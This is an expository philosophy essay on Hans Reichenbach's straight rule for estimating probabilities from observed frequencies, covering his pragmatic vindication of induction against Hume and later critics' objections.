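# Reichenbach's straight rule: estimating probabilities from observed frequencies, and what justifies it

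## What the straight rule says and the problem it was meant to solve

The straight rule is a method for estimating a probability from past cases. If m of n observed cases had some property, the rule takes m/n as the estimate of that property's probability and updates it with each new case. A hospital that lost 12 of its last 400 patients after a certain operation would estimate the probability of death at 12/400, or 3%. Most people do this without thinking of it as a rule. It interests philosophers because it goes beyond its evidence. The 400 operations are in the past, but the estimate matters mainly to future patients.

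Hans Reichenbach (1891–1953), a German philosopher of science, made the straight rule the basis of all induction, meaning reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. He claimed only that the rule will work if any method will, not that it is reliable.

Suppose someone tosses a coin twenty times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

1 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1

| Tosses so far (n) | Heads so far (m) | Estimate m/n |
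|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.55 |

The share m/n is the relative frequency of heads among the first n tosses. Writing h_n for it, and x for the next result (1 or 0), the revision works like this:

h_(n+1) = h_n + (x − h_n)/(n + 1)

A tail on toss 21 would lower the estimate from 0.55 to 0.524, and a head would raise it to 0.571. Each new toss counts for less than the one before, because the gap between the new result and the old estimate is divided by the total number of tosses, which keeps growing. Only the totals matter, so shuffling the first twenty results would leave the estimate after toss 20 at 0.55. The estimate also doesn't reflect the amount of evidence behind it, since 11 heads in 20 tosses and 11,000 in 20,000 both give 0.55.

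Someone who uses the rule to predict is betting that the observed frequency will stay roughly the same as the series continues. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) says that if the first n events show the frequency h_n, we assume that for any longer stretch of s events the frequency h_s will lie between h_n − ε and h_n + ε, where ε is some small number. Traditional induction, which assumes that whatever has happened every time so far will keep happening, is the special case h_n = 1.

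### Frequencies that settle down

Reichenbach's target was the limiting frequency, the number that the relative frequency approaches, and stays as close to as one likes, when the sequence goes on without end. In symbols, the sequence has the limiting frequency p if

for every ε > 0 there is an N such that |h_n − p| < ε for all n ≥ N.

For any margin, however narrow, there is a point N in the sequence after which the relative frequency stays within that margin of p. N usually grows as the margin shrinks.

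The strictly alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … is a good test of the definition. After an even number of terms, the relative frequency of 1s is exactly 1/2. After an odd number n, it exceeds 1/2 by 1/(2n). For a margin of 0.01, N = 50 is enough, because the excess is 1/102 at the 51st term and never larger after that. The limit is 1/2, as one would expect from a fair coin, even though the sequence is not random.

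Some theorists wanted to keep the word "probability" for random sequences. The mathematician Richard von Mises, Reichenbach's colleague in Berlin and Istanbul, built his theory on sequences that satisfy a strong requirement of randomness. In *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, Reichenbach explicitly counted a regular alternation of 0s and 1s as a probability sequence, and treated random sequences as one type among many. Anyone who notices the pattern in the alternating sequence can predict every term, while an observer who only applies the straight rule to the whole run keeps estimating about 1/2. That estimate is correct for how often 1s occur, but someone who wants to know what comes after a 0 has to count only the terms that follow 0s.

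Some sequences have no limiting frequency. One example starts with one 1, then two 0s, four 1s and eight 0s, with each block twice as long as the last. The relative frequency of 1s is exactly 1/3 at the end of every block of 0s but approaches 2/3 at the ends of the blocks of 1s, so it never converges. The straight rule still gives an estimate at each step, but there is no limiting frequency for it to estimate.

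Even when a limit exists, no finite beginning of the sequence determines it. If a million 0s are added to the front of the alternating sequence, the limit is still 1/2, but an observer who stopped after the first million terms would have estimated 0. Mathematicians can sometimes find the limit anyway because they know the law that generates the sequence. Reichenbach's example, taken from Henri Poincaré, is the last digits in a table of logarithms, where one can prove that odd and even digits each have a limiting frequency of 1/2. With coin tosses or patients, an observer has no such law and can only count.

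Nobody tosses a coin infinitely often, and Reichenbach regarded the infinite sequence as an idealisation, like the points and lines without width in geometry. For applications he needed a practical limit, his term for a frequency that settles down within the stretch of a sequence that people can observe. A sequence whose frequency stays steady for as long as anyone watches has a practical limit even if the frequency drifts afterwards, but a sequence that converges only after a billion years does not.

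### Two meanings of "true probability"

If m/n is an estimate, there has to be something it estimates, and the phrase "true probability" is ambiguous here.

For Reichenbach, the probability of heads meant the limiting frequency of heads in this very sequence of tosses. The straight rule therefore uses the frequency observed so far to estimate the frequency in the long run. If the frequency of heads for the coin above settles at 0.55, then 0.55 is the true probability of heads, and there is no further fact about the coin that the estimate could get wrong.

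Many people instead use "probability" to mean the chance of heads, a feature of the coin and the way someone tosses it that exists before the first toss. A coin that someone tosses once and then melts down had a chance of landing heads, although the only frequency it ever produced is 0 or 1. On this reading, someone who uses the straight rule has to assume not only that the observed frequency will persist, but also that the long-run frequency lies near the chance. The concept of chance does not guarantee this, since a fair coin could land heads every time. The law of large numbers connects the long-run frequency to the chance, but only for independent trials that all have the same chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach* points out that Reichenbach could not assume those conditions without arguing in a circle, because they are claims about cases nobody has observed.

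Strictly speaking, the frequency reading gives no meaning to "the probability that this toss will land heads". Reichenbach accepted this and described the probability of a single event as a fictitious property that people transfer from the sequence to the event. The transfer is useful because someone who always bets on an outcome with a frequency of 5/6 will be right in 5/6 of the bets.

Limiting frequencies can also violate the standard axioms of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. If we go through the whole numbers in order, each one occurs once and so has the limiting frequency 0, yet the frequency of "some number or other" is 1. The axioms rule this out because they do not let infinitely many zeros add up to 1. I doubt this matters much for a rule that estimates one frequency at a time, but it means that limiting frequencies cannot simply replace chances throughout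 probability theory.

### Hume's objection

On any reading, the rule faces the objection that the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised against induction in the eighteenth century. There seem to be two ways to show that observed frequencies are a guide to unobserved ones, and Hume argued that both fail. The first is to prove it by logic. But eleven heads in twenty tosses are consistent with any continuation, so one can suppose without contradiction that the next thousand tosses all come up tails. The second is to appeal to experience and say that frequencies have generally persisted in the past. But that argument moves from observed cases of persistence to unobserved ones, which is the kind of step in question. Hume concluded that people reason this way out of habit.

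Reichenbach accepted both halves of the argument and expected them to stand for as long as there is a scientific philosophy. He rejected habit as an answer because some habits are bad, and the question is whether this one is good. He was equally impatient with positivist contemporaries who proposed that a statement about the future really means a report of the past observations behind it. This makes the inference safe, but its conclusion no longer tells anyone what to expect. Reichenbach instead denied that justifying an inference requires showing its conclusion to be true.

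He also complained that earlier logicians, among them John Stuart Mill and John Venn, had disregarded Hume when writing about induction. This looks unfair to Venn, at least. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Venn was perhaps the first to connect Hume's critique of causation with a critique of induction. Venn held that the uniformity of nature cannot be logically proved and that people must simply postulate it. Reichenbach presumably would have found that answer too weak, but Venn had seen the problem.

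### Forerunners, publications and the name

The idea that frequencies reveal probabilities is much older than Reichenbach. Jacob Bernoulli proved the first version of the law of large numbers, published in 1713, and hoped it would let people learn unknown chances from experience. But his theorem gives the frequencies to expect when the chance is already known, while the straight rule estimates an unknown probability from observed frequencies.

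The classical method for inferring probabilities from observed frequencies was the rule of succession, which *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell 1989) traces to Thomas Bayes, Richard Price and Pierre-Simon Laplace. After m successes in m trials, the rule gives (m + 1)/(m + 2) as the probability of another success. Laplace applied it to five thousand years of sunrises and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day, whereas the straight rule would give certainty. Venn ridiculed Laplace's rule for giving odds of two to one after a single observation. His complaint applies more strongly to the straight rule, which gives a probability of 1 after one success.

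Reichenbach came to his position slowly. His 1915 doctoral thesis treated the existence of probabilities as a precondition of all empirical knowledge, in the manner of Kant. A 1930 essay replaced this with the principle that observed frequencies will continue to hold, which he supported with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an uneasy mixture of convergence arguments and psychological habit. The mature theory first appeared in 1933, in five pages of *Erkenntnis*, the journal he edited with Rudolf Carnap. His 1935 German book, *Wahrscheinlichkeitslehre*, gave a fuller version. *Experience and Prediction* presented the argument in English in 1938, and a revised translation of the German book appeared in 1949 as *The Theory of Probability*.

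In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach called the rule the "principle of induction" or the "inductive principle". The name "straight rule" seems to come from Carnap. His *On Inductive Logic* (1945) describes the rule without naming it, as the practice of "other authors" who take the observed frequency as the probability that the next individual has the property. By 1949 he had drafted a 45-page chapter titled *The Straight Rule* (Carnap 1949) for a planned second volume on the foundations of probability. This is strong evidence that Carnap used the term early, and weaker evidence that he invented it.

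Carnap was asking how strongly evidence supports a prediction about the next case. He considered this support a logical relation between sentences, distinct from long-run frequency. The fraction m/n looks like a poor measure of it, because if all three observed cases have the property, it makes the fourth certain to have it too. Reichenbach, however, was using m/n as a provisional estimate of the limit of the relative frequency, an estimate that later cases would correct.

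### One rule for all induction

Reichenbach held that the straight rule is the only kind of inference in science whose conclusions go beyond its premises, and that all other scientific inference is deduction.

The argument depends on the frequency reading. If a probability is a limiting frequency, then the laws for combining probabilities are arithmetic. When 30% of cases are A, 20% are B and none are both, 50% are A or B, whatever nature is like. The whole calculus of probability is therefore deductive, including Bayes's theorem for revising probabilities on new evidence. Causal laws do not need a separate kind of inference either, because a law without exceptions is just a limiting frequency of 1. Only the initial probabilities remain to be explained. For sequences that arrive case by case, they come from counting the cases observed so far and taking the frequency among them as an estimate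 of the limit.

One difficulty for the rule is that scientists often overrule the frequencies they observe. Reichenbach's example was carbon, which nobody had melted at the time. Applied to carbon alone, the straight rule implies that it never melts. Chemists expected it to melt at a high enough temperature, because nearly every other substance had. Reichenbach replied that the chemists were applying the rule a second time, to a sequence of substances, and using the second result to correct the first.

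He worked the idea out numerically with urns. Three urns contain white balls in the proportions 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4. Someone picks an urn at random, draws four balls, returning each one before the next draw, and gets three white. The straight rule estimates 3/4. The probabilities of drawing three whites from the three urns are in the ratio 3 : 16 : 27, so the probability that this is the 3/4 urn is 27/46, about 0.59, and the estimate is probably right. If there are instead nineteen urns with the proportion 1/4 and one with 3/4, the same draws give the 3/4 urn a probability of only 9/28, about 0.32, and the true proportion is more likely to be 1/4.

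Reichenbach called a bet of this kind a "posit", a statement that people use as if it were true without claiming that it is. An observer who knows only the four draws makes a blind posit, without knowing how good it is. An observer who also knows the urns can make an appraised posit, whose weight is known. But knowledge of the urns generally comes from counting at a higher level, where the posit is again blind. So the chain of posits always ends in a plain application of the straight rule.

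Reichenbach read Newton's theory of gravitation the same way. Galileo had found a regularity in falling bodies, and Kepler others in the motion of the planets. Newton's formula covered both, so observations of planets came to support the law of falling bodies, and vice versa. Critics could object that every finite set of observations fits some formula. Reichenbach agreed, but said that the simple formula is the one that predicts well, which makes the preference for simplicity inductive too.

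I think this is the least convincing part of his position. The urn calculation works because someone already knows what is in the urns and how often each one gets picked. Ernest Nagel, reviewing the German book in 1936, asked how a frequency could supply that starting probability for a scientific theory, given that nobody knows which class of theories to count it in or how many theories in that class are true. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with adequate statistics, but did not explain how one would get statistics on the truth of theories. The straight rule does not depend on the answer. Someone who doubts that all of science reduces to counting can still ask whether m/n is the right estimate for a plain run of cases.

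## Reichenbach's argument that the rule will work if anything will

Hume looked for a proof that induction will succeed. Such a proof would justify the straight rule, but Reichenbach thought a weaker argument could also justify it. People who do not know what will happen may still be able to show that one assumption about the future is the best they can make, given what they know.

Reichenbach's example is a man with a grave disease. The physician cannot tell whether an operation will save him, but knows that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation". That is reason enough to operate. Reichenbach used only the logical form of the example, because the physician learned what surgery can do from earlier patients, and so by induction. A justification of induction that relied on such knowledge would be circular, so the claim "if anything works, this does" has to follow from logic and definitions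 alone.

### The premises

For a sequence of cases that arrive one by one, the argument of *Experience and Prediction* runs roughly like this:

1. The aim of induction is to find limiting frequencies.
2. The sequence either has a limiting frequency or has none.
3. If it has one, someone who keeps applying the straight rule will come within any chosen margin of it after finitely many cases, and will stay within that margin from then on.
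4. If it has none, no method will find one.
5. So if any method finds the limiting frequency, the straight rule does.

Premise 2 is a matter of logic. A single sequence either has a limiting frequency or lacks one. Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, discusses the philosopher Wesley Salmon's complaint that the argument rests on a false dichotomy, since nature can be more or less uniform. The complaint is fair against summaries that begin "either nature is uniform or it is not", but not against this claim about a single sequence.

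Premise 3 restates the definition of a limit. In the earlier example of an alternating sequence with a million 0s in front, the limiting frequency is 1/2. Once the alternation has begun, the straight rule's estimate after n terms is about 1/2 − 500,000/n. The estimate is 0.25 after two million terms, 0.45 after ten million, and within 0.01 of the limit from fifty million terms on. Reichenbach contrasts the straight rule with the method of a man who always adds some fixed amount to the observed frequency. If he adds 0.05, his estimates in this sequence approach 0.55 instead of 1/2.

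Premise 4 is trivial, because there is no limit to find. That leaves premise 1, which reflects Reichenbach's choice of aim for induction. People usually say that the aim is to foresee the future, but he considered this too vague to reason about. On his frequency reading, anyone who wants to apply probabilities needs limits. He also thought his aim was wider than the usual one, which it includes as the case where the limit is 1. He called a world "predictable" if it is orderly enough for people to construct sequences with limits, and admitted that nobody knows whether ours is. Most of the important objections concern either this choice of aim or how people want to use the conclusion.

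### Bets instead of assertions

The guarantee in premise 3 covers the whole procedure of estimating and correcting, not any single estimate. A hospital that has counted 12 deaths in 400 operations cannot show that 3% is close to the limit, or even probably close.

Reichenbach dealt with this by treating the estimate as a posit. The hospital bets on 3% and is ready to replace the number. This is a blind posit because its weight is unknown, whereas a bet that a die will not show a six has a weight of 5/6. Reichenbach admitted that a blind posit may be "a rather bad one" even if it is the best available. He called the procedure the method of anticipation. At each step the bettor acts as if the frequency had already settled, and changes the number when this turns out to be wrong.

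In 1949 Reichenbach wrote about this to Bertrand Russell, who had criticised his treatment of induction. In the letter, which Shaffer quotes, Reichenbach counted it a merit of his theory that "there are other reasons to make assertions than reasons based on belief". A gambler can have a good reason to bet on a horse without believing that it will win.

### Validation and vindication

The philosopher Herbert Feigl, a founding member of the Vienna Circle, called this kind of defence vindication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Feigl* explains that he distinguished it from validation, which derives a claim from principles that people already accept. Vindication shows that adopting a principle or a course of action serves some end. The hospital can validate its estimate of 3% because the estimate follows from the counts by the straight rule. Validating the rule itself would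 require a more basic principle of induction, which would itself need justifying. But we can still ask whether adopting the rule serves the aim of people who make predictions. Feigl similarly held that particular ethical norms can be derived from the highest principles of a moral system, but that those principles can only be vindicated.

Feigl had already proposed vindicating induction in his 1927 doctoral dissertation, partly in opposition to the view Reichenbach was then defending. Ordinary vindications depend on inductive evidence. In *On the Vindication of Induction* (1961), Feigl gives the example of a prospector who indulges in wishful thinking by searching for gold with no reason to expect any in the area. Nobody can have such evidence for induction as a whole without arguing in a circle, so Feigl called its vindication a limiting or degenerate case.

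Reichenbach's best-known comparison is with a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea. Nobody can tell him whether there are fish there, but Reichenbach advises him to cast his net anyway, because otherwise he is certain to get nothing. A real fisherman would have some idea where fish live. Reichenbach's has none, and Reichenbach insisted that this does not matter. When he wrote that we may as well "take our chance", he explained that he meant only that nobody had proved success impossible, not that it had some probability.

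None of his comparisons fits exactly. The physician says that surgery is the only possible remedy, but the straight rule is not the only method that reaches the limit. Reichenbach conceded that any method that adds to m/n a correction shrinking to zero will also reach it. The fisherman may cast his net where there are fish and catch none, but the straight rule always reaches the limit if there is one. In *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, he used a better comparison, Magellan's search for a passage through the Americas. Magellan had no guarantee that a passage existed, but to find one he had to sail along the coast until he reached it.

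### The argument as a decision

Reichenbach was informal about why it is rational to choose a method on the ground that it works if anything does. Shaffer fills this in with two principles from decision theory. Both apply when the person choosing can rank the outcomes but has no probabilities for them. Slightly simplified, the choice looks like this:

| | The world is orderly enough for induction | The world is not orderly enough |
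|---|---|---|
| Use induction | Assured success in the long run | Failure |
| Do not use it | Possible success in the long run | Failure |

The statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Here the worst outcomes are equal, since both options can end in failure, so Shaffer uses a version of the rule that breaks ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes. This version favors induction because assured success is better than possible success. The dominance principle also favors induction, and more directly. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. Induction does equally well in the right-hand column and better in the left.

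The argument depends on the entries being correct. Induction loses its advantage if some other method can succeed in a disorderly world, or if a third option has a better outcome there than failure. Critics have made both objections.

### Predictable worlds without limits

In 1936 the physicist and logician Paul Hertz objected that Reichenbach's aim demands too much, because a world might be predictable even though its frequencies have no limits. The sequence of alternating blocks of 1s and 0s, each twice as long as the last, is a simple case. Counting the blocks from zero, block k has 2^k terms, so the blocks up to and including block k have 2^(k+1) − 1 terms in all. The 1s are in the even-numbered blocks. After block 2r there are

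1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^r = (4^(r+1) − 1)/3

of them, and the total number of terms is 2·4^r − 1, so the relative frequency of 1s approaches 2/3. The next block brings the total to 4^(r+1) − 1 without adding any 1s, and the frequency falls to exactly 1/3.

| Terms so far | 1s so far | Straight rule's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 127 | 85 | 0.669 |
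| 255 | 85 | 0.333 |

The estimates swing like this forever. But anyone who knows how the blocks are built can predict every term. Even someone who knows nothing about the blocks and bets that each term will match the one before is wrong only nine times from the second term through the 1,023rd. So premise 4 is true here, since no method finds a limit, but several methods predict very well.

Reichenbach replied that he never required every sequence to have a limit, only that some do and that people can describe the others by means of them. He called a sequence "reducible" if it breaks up into identifiable subsequences that have limits, and his example was sequences that oscillate between two frequencies. In the doubling blocks, one can sort the terms by the term just before them. Among the first 1,023 terms, 341 come after a 1, and 336 of these (98.5%) are 1s. Another 681 come after a 0, and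 only 4 of these (0.6%) are 1s. As the sequence continues, these frequencies approach 1 and 0, so the straight rule succeeds on both parts even though it fails on the whole sequence.

This reply applies to every sequence that some rule predicts perfectly. If a rule correctly predicts each term from the terms before it, the terms for which it predicts 1 form a subsequence containing only 1s, and the rest form a subsequence containing only 0s. The sequence is therefore reducible in Reichenbach's sense. The subsequences must be ones that a person can pick out in advance. Otherwise the reply would be empty, because any sequence of 0s and 1s can be split into its 0s and its 1s once somebody has seen them.

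The straight rule does not tell anyone which subsequences to look at. Reichenbach claimed that the inductive procedure would lead "automatically" to the ones with limits, but this seems optimistic. The terms of a sequence can be sorted in endlessly many ways, and someone who counts the whole sequence sees only a frequency that keeps changing. Counting can confirm that sorting by the previous term works, but only after somebody has thought of it. Reichenbach is therefore entitled to say that if a sequence is predictable, there is some way of dividing it up on which the straight rule works. This is a much weaker claim than that whoever uses the rule will succeed if anyone can.

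### The clairvoyant

Reichenbach then considered a harder case that an opponent might raise, in which no sequence of events in the world has a limiting frequency but a clairvoyant can foretell each event individually. The clairvoyant would seem to foresee the future even though there are no limiting frequencies.

Reichenbach answered that the clairvoyant's record is itself a sequence, with C for each correct prediction and not-C for each wrong one. If she is perfect, the frequency of C is 1, and if she is imperfect but still good, it has a limit below 1. Either way, the world contains a sequence with a limit after all. And anyone who wants to know whether to trust her has to count her successes and assume that they will continue at about the same rate, which means applying the straight rule. Reichenbach concluded that wherever prediction is possible, there are limiting frequencies that the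 rule can be used to find.

One weakness of the argument is that a prophet can be useful without having a limiting success rate. Suppose the predictions are divided into blocks, each twice as long as the last, and a prophet is always right in the even-numbered blocks and right half the time in the others. Her predictions are useful, but her success rate has no limit because it keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 5/6. Reichenbach could reply that her record is reducible, since her success rate has a limit within each kind of block, so perhaps this weakness is not too serious.

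The more important gap is that the argument shows only that the rule can identify a reliable predictor. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, supposes that the frequency of death among people who eat death cap mushrooms never settles down, and that a soothsayer can say whether the next eater will die. Applying the straight rule to the soothsayer's record will show that she is reliable. But the rule is no better than before when applied to the eaters themselves, which is the use Reichenbach set out to defend. Brian Skyrms had made the same objection in the 1970s.

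The natural next step is to let the observer adopt the soothsayer's predictions. Reichenbach came close to this in *The Theory of Probability*, where he said we would stop consulting a prophet whose success rate was low, which implies that we would go on consulting a successful one. But Schurz (2021) points out in *Reichenbach's best alternative account to the problem of induction* that Reichenbach neither showed nor tried to show that an observer who does this will be as successful as the prophet. That takes a separate proof, which came much later and covers only methods whose predictions the observer can see.

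The clairvoyant is a problem for the argument even in an orderly world. A fair coin normally has a limiting frequency of 1/2, and the straight rule finds it. But an observer who has found it still calls only about half the tosses correctly, while the clairvoyant calls them all. If the two forecast the share of heads in batches of ten tosses, the observer will typically be off by about 0.16 and the clairvoyant will be exactly right. An observer can do even worse on the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Suppose a bettor always backs whichever outcome has been more frequent so far, and backs 1 when there is a tie. He bets on 1 and sees 0, then bets on 0 and sees 1, and so on. He loses every bet, even though his estimate of the limiting frequency converges to the correct value of 1/2.

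Schurz concludes that Reichenbach changed the aim of prediction, rather than making it more precise, when he replaced it with the aim of finding limits. Reichenbach's claim that single-event predictions are just the special case where the limit is 1 doesn't answer this objection. Where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who says each evening whether it will rain tomorrow is predicting single events, though the frequency of rain is 0.7.

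*The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, a 1969 Princeton dissertation, traces the problem to a missing rule. The straight rule goes from an observed frequency to a probability, and a second rule is needed to go from that probability to a prediction about an event. Reichenbach defended the second rule on the ground that betting on the more frequent outcome wins more often. But the dissertation concludes that this helps only someone who already knows the probability, expects to deal with almost all the members of the sequence, and knows what is at stake in the bets. The straight rule doesn't provide knowledge of the probability, because it yields only a blind posit. This looks right, and it means that even if premises 1 to 5 succeeded completely, they would justify only half of what people do when they learn from frequencies.

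### Convergence that comes too late

People observe only finite, usually short, stretches of a sequence. A frequency could converge so late that nobody ever sees any sign of it, and then the straight rule would be useless even though the limit exists.

Reichenbach accepted that a limit might arrive too late for people to observe it, but denied that this undermines his argument. The argument already allowed for there being no limit, and for human purposes a limit that arrives too late is the same as no limit. He then restated the argument for practical limits, which arrive in time for people to observe them, and thought the same proof would apply.

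Reichenbach's argument carries over only in part to a finite stretch of observations. Suppose that from case N until the end of the stretch, the frequency stays within some margin of p. Then the straight rule's estimates also stay within that margin, because they are the observed frequencies. But the rule is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as any other method. In an endless sequence, a delay is harmless in the long run, because infinitely many cases remain after N, however large N is. In a finite stretch, a longer delay leaves fewer cases in which the rule is reliable. If people will observe 1,000 cases and the frequency settles at 0.7 only from case 900, the rule is reliable for the last hundred, while someone who guessed 0.7 at the start had the right answer for all thousand. Schurz makes this criticism, and Reichenbach himself explained why it matters when he wrote that people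 who apply probabilities want the limit while the sequence is still unfinished.

It is also unclear what counts as settling down, because Reichenbach asked for "sufficient" convergence without specifying how much. Relative frequencies change more slowly as cases accumulate. After n cases, the next s cases can change the frequency by at most s/(n + s). So if the first 990,000 terms are all 0s and the next 10,000 are all 1s, the relative frequency of 1s rises only to 0.01. Someone who looked only at the running average over those 10,000 terms would think the frequency had settled, even though every new term was a 1. To be useful, a practical limit has to hold over a stretch that is long compared with what came before.

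Reichenbach fell back on his comparison with geometry. He expected results about infinite sequences to hold approximately for practical limits, as theorems about ideal lines do for thin ones. Schurz calls this a crucial error. A thin line is close to an ideal one, but the frequency in the first n cases can differ from the limit by as much as 1, however large n is. Saying how close the frequency probably is to the limit after 400 cases requires assumptions about how the cases come about, which Reichenbach's argument was meant to do without.

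### Declining to estimate

Unlike Reichenbach's fisherman, who loses nothing by casting his net, people who make predictions can lose something. Briesen argues that if the only aim were to have as many true beliefs as possible, it would be rational to believe everything. The aim must therefore also include avoiding false beliefs, which makes suspending judgement an option that Reichenbach's argument leaves out. In a world where relative frequencies have no limits, suspending judgement avoids the false beliefs that the straight rule produces.

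Assigning values to the outcomes shows how much this changes. Let finding the limit have the value s, a failed attempt −c, and abstaining 0.

| | There is a limit | There is none |
|---|---|---|
| Use the straight rule | s | −c |
| Suspend judgement | 0 | 0 |

Neither option dominates the other any more. The maximin rule now favours suspending judgement, because the worst outcome of abstaining is 0 and the worst outcome of using the straight rule is −c. Maximising expected value favours the straight rule only if the probability that a limit exists is greater than c/(s + c). But on Reichenbach's account, nobody has such a probability before making any inductions.

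Reichenbach could partly reply that a posit is a bet and not a belief, so a bettor whose posit fails has not acquired a false belief. This answers the objection as long as false beliefs are the only harm. It doesn't help if failed predictions lead to lost money or deaths, as they often do.

The better reply is that people often cannot abstain. Reichenbach describes a driver who wants to turn right. Nobody can prove that turning the wheel to the right will turn the car right, and some cars do not follow the wheel. But a driver in a moving car has to do something with the wheel, and doing nothing is also a choice with consequences. Briesen thinks this appeal to practical necessity is probably the only way to deal with the objection, but that it has a drawback, since the justification then depends on people's need to act and not only on their interest in the truth.

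Reichenbach would probably have accepted that consequence without complaint. He held that scientific statements must be usable for action, and he criticised Hume for being content with a result that left them useless. But the reply limits the argument to people who have decisions to make, such as drivers and surgeons. An astronomer who has seen a few objects of a new type, and has no decision to make about them, could wait for more before estimating anything, and Reichenbach's argument gives no reason not to.

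### An estimate for today

The remaining difficulty, perhaps the most basic, is that the guarantee gives the hospital no reason to tell its next patient 3% rather than 90%. The 12 deaths in 400 operations are compatible with any limiting frequency from 0 to 1. Someone could answer "90%" for the first million operations, whatever happens, and follow the straight rule after that. This policy is absurd, but it converges to the limit whenever there is one, as the straight rule does.

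Reichenbach remarked that, because only the continued procedure carries the guarantee, the idea seems to have no application to the individual case. His solution was the blind posit. The hospital bets on 3% because this is its best bet, even though nobody knows how good it is. With a die, "best bet" has a clear meaning, because the frequency of each outcome gives each bet a weight and fixes which one wins most often. A blind posit has no such weight, and the theorem compares procedures over an endless run, not bets on a single occasion, so calling 3% the best bet for today goes beyond what he proved.

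The comparison with Magellan fails here too. Magellan could tell when he had reached the strait, but nothing in the data marks the point at which the straight rule's estimates come close to the limit and stay close. For this reason the critics John Lenz and Nicholas Rescher, whose objections Schurz endorses, denied that the rule is a way of finding limits. The theorem guarantees that there is an N after which the estimates are good, but a person who has to act needs to know whether N has already passed.

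Briesen is less troubled by this. He thinks science is open-ended because nobody ever knows whether the limit has been reached, and that this does not make the method irrational. His view is reasonable for science as a whole, which can keep correcting itself indefinitely, but it is less helpful to a patient who has to decide this week whether to have the operation.

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour argues, in a passage that Shaffer quotes, that Reichenbach gives no reason to think that inductive conclusions are likely to any degree to be true, and that his result is compatible with the deepest scepticism. Reichenbach accepted the first point, telling Russell that before anyone has made any inductions, the inductive conclusion "is not probable". He and BonJour differ over whether an answer to Hume has to show more than Reichenbach's argument does. Most philosophers seem to have thought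 that it does, or that there was no genuine problem. Salmon (1991), in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, acknowledged that Reichenbach's arguments had persuaded few others, but maintained that the programme can succeed with some additions, a crucial one of which is in Reichenbach's own writings.

The theorem at the centre of the argument is correct. If a sequence has a limiting frequency p, then for every margin around p there is a case after which m/n stays within that margin. So if any method's estimates converge to p, the straight rule's do too, even when the sequence records a forecaster's successes and failures. Schurz calls this result more or less trivial, and it does follow directly from the definition of a limit. The argument could not rely on a premise about how nature behaves, because any such premise would have been open to Hume's objection. Its conclusion is therefore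 conditional. It applies to real sequences that have limits, but does not imply that any do, and it does not establish how soon the estimates become good or what to expect of the next case.

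## Why this rule and not another that also converges

Reichenbach's argument shows that the straight rule finds the limiting frequency whenever there is one. But many other rules do the same, so the argument does not explain why a hospital with 12 deaths in 400 operations should estimate m/n and nothing else. Take any rule of the form

estimate after n cases = m/n + c(n),

where the correction c(n) shrinks to zero as n grows and never pushes the estimate below 0 or above 1. If the limiting frequency is p, the estimate misses it by at most |m/n − p| + |c(n)|. For any margin ε, both terms eventually stay below ε/2, and from then on the estimate stays within ε of p. So every rule of this form passes Reichenbach's test.

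Any rule whose estimates converge to the limiting frequency can be written as the observed frequency plus a correction that shrinks to zero. The correction is the difference between the rule's estimate and the observed frequency, and it must shrink to zero because both approach the same limit, p.

The correction may depend on the data as well as on n. The family therefore includes the absurd policy of answering 0.9 for the first million cases and m/n afterwards, where c(n) = 0.9 − m/n up to the millionth case and c(n) = 0 after it. As Nielsen and Wofsey point out in *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence*, for any finite collection of possible records and any answers to them, some convergent rule gives exactly those answers. A person only ever makes finitely many estimates, so convergence alone cannot rule out any set of estimates a person might make.

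### Smallest risk and simplicity

Reichenbach knew about this family of rules and gave two reasons for choosing c(n) = 0. One, in *Experience and Prediction*, was that this choice carries the smallest risk. A correction could speed up or delay the estimate's approach to the limit, and someone who picks one arbitrarily doesn't know which it will do.

Symmetry gives a good argument against corrections that depend only on n, the number of observations. Suppose someone adds 0.05 to the observed frequency after twenty tosses. If 11 of the tosses were heads and the limit is 1/2, the estimate moves from 0.55 to 0.60 and the error doubles. The mirror-image sequence, with heads and tails swapped, has 9 heads, and the same correction moves the estimate from 0.45 to 0.50. The correction replaces two errors of 0.05 with one of 0.10 and one of zero. In general, the worse of the two errors grows by the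 size of the correction. Someone with no reason to expect a sequence rather than its mirror image therefore minimizes the worse error by adding nothing.

The argument fails for corrections that depend on the data. Suppose a rule moves every estimate slightly towards 1/2. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … its estimates are closer to the limit than the straight rule's after every odd-numbered term, and equally close after every even-numbered one. On a sequence of all 1s, they are always further away. Both comparisons still hold if 0s and 1s are swapped. Reichenbach is right that such a correction "may worsen the convergence", but it may also improve it.

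Defining risk as the largest error that the data leave open does not justify the straight rule either. After any finite number of cases, the limit can still be any number from 0 to 1, so an estimate e could be wrong by as much as e or 1 − e, whichever is larger. This maximum error is smallest when e is 1/2, whatever the data. After three heads in three tosses, the straight rule's estimate of 1 is as risky as any estimate can be.

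The other reason was simplicity. *The Theory of Probability* treats the convergent rules as equivalent descriptions, so convenience can settle the choice, and m/n is the easiest formula to handle. Reichenbach generally distinguished two kinds of simplicity. Measuring in metres is simpler than measuring in yards and inches, but it doesn't make the measurements truer. He considered the preference for simple physical laws, by contrast, to be inductive. The preference for c(n) = 0 was supposed to be like the choice of metres.

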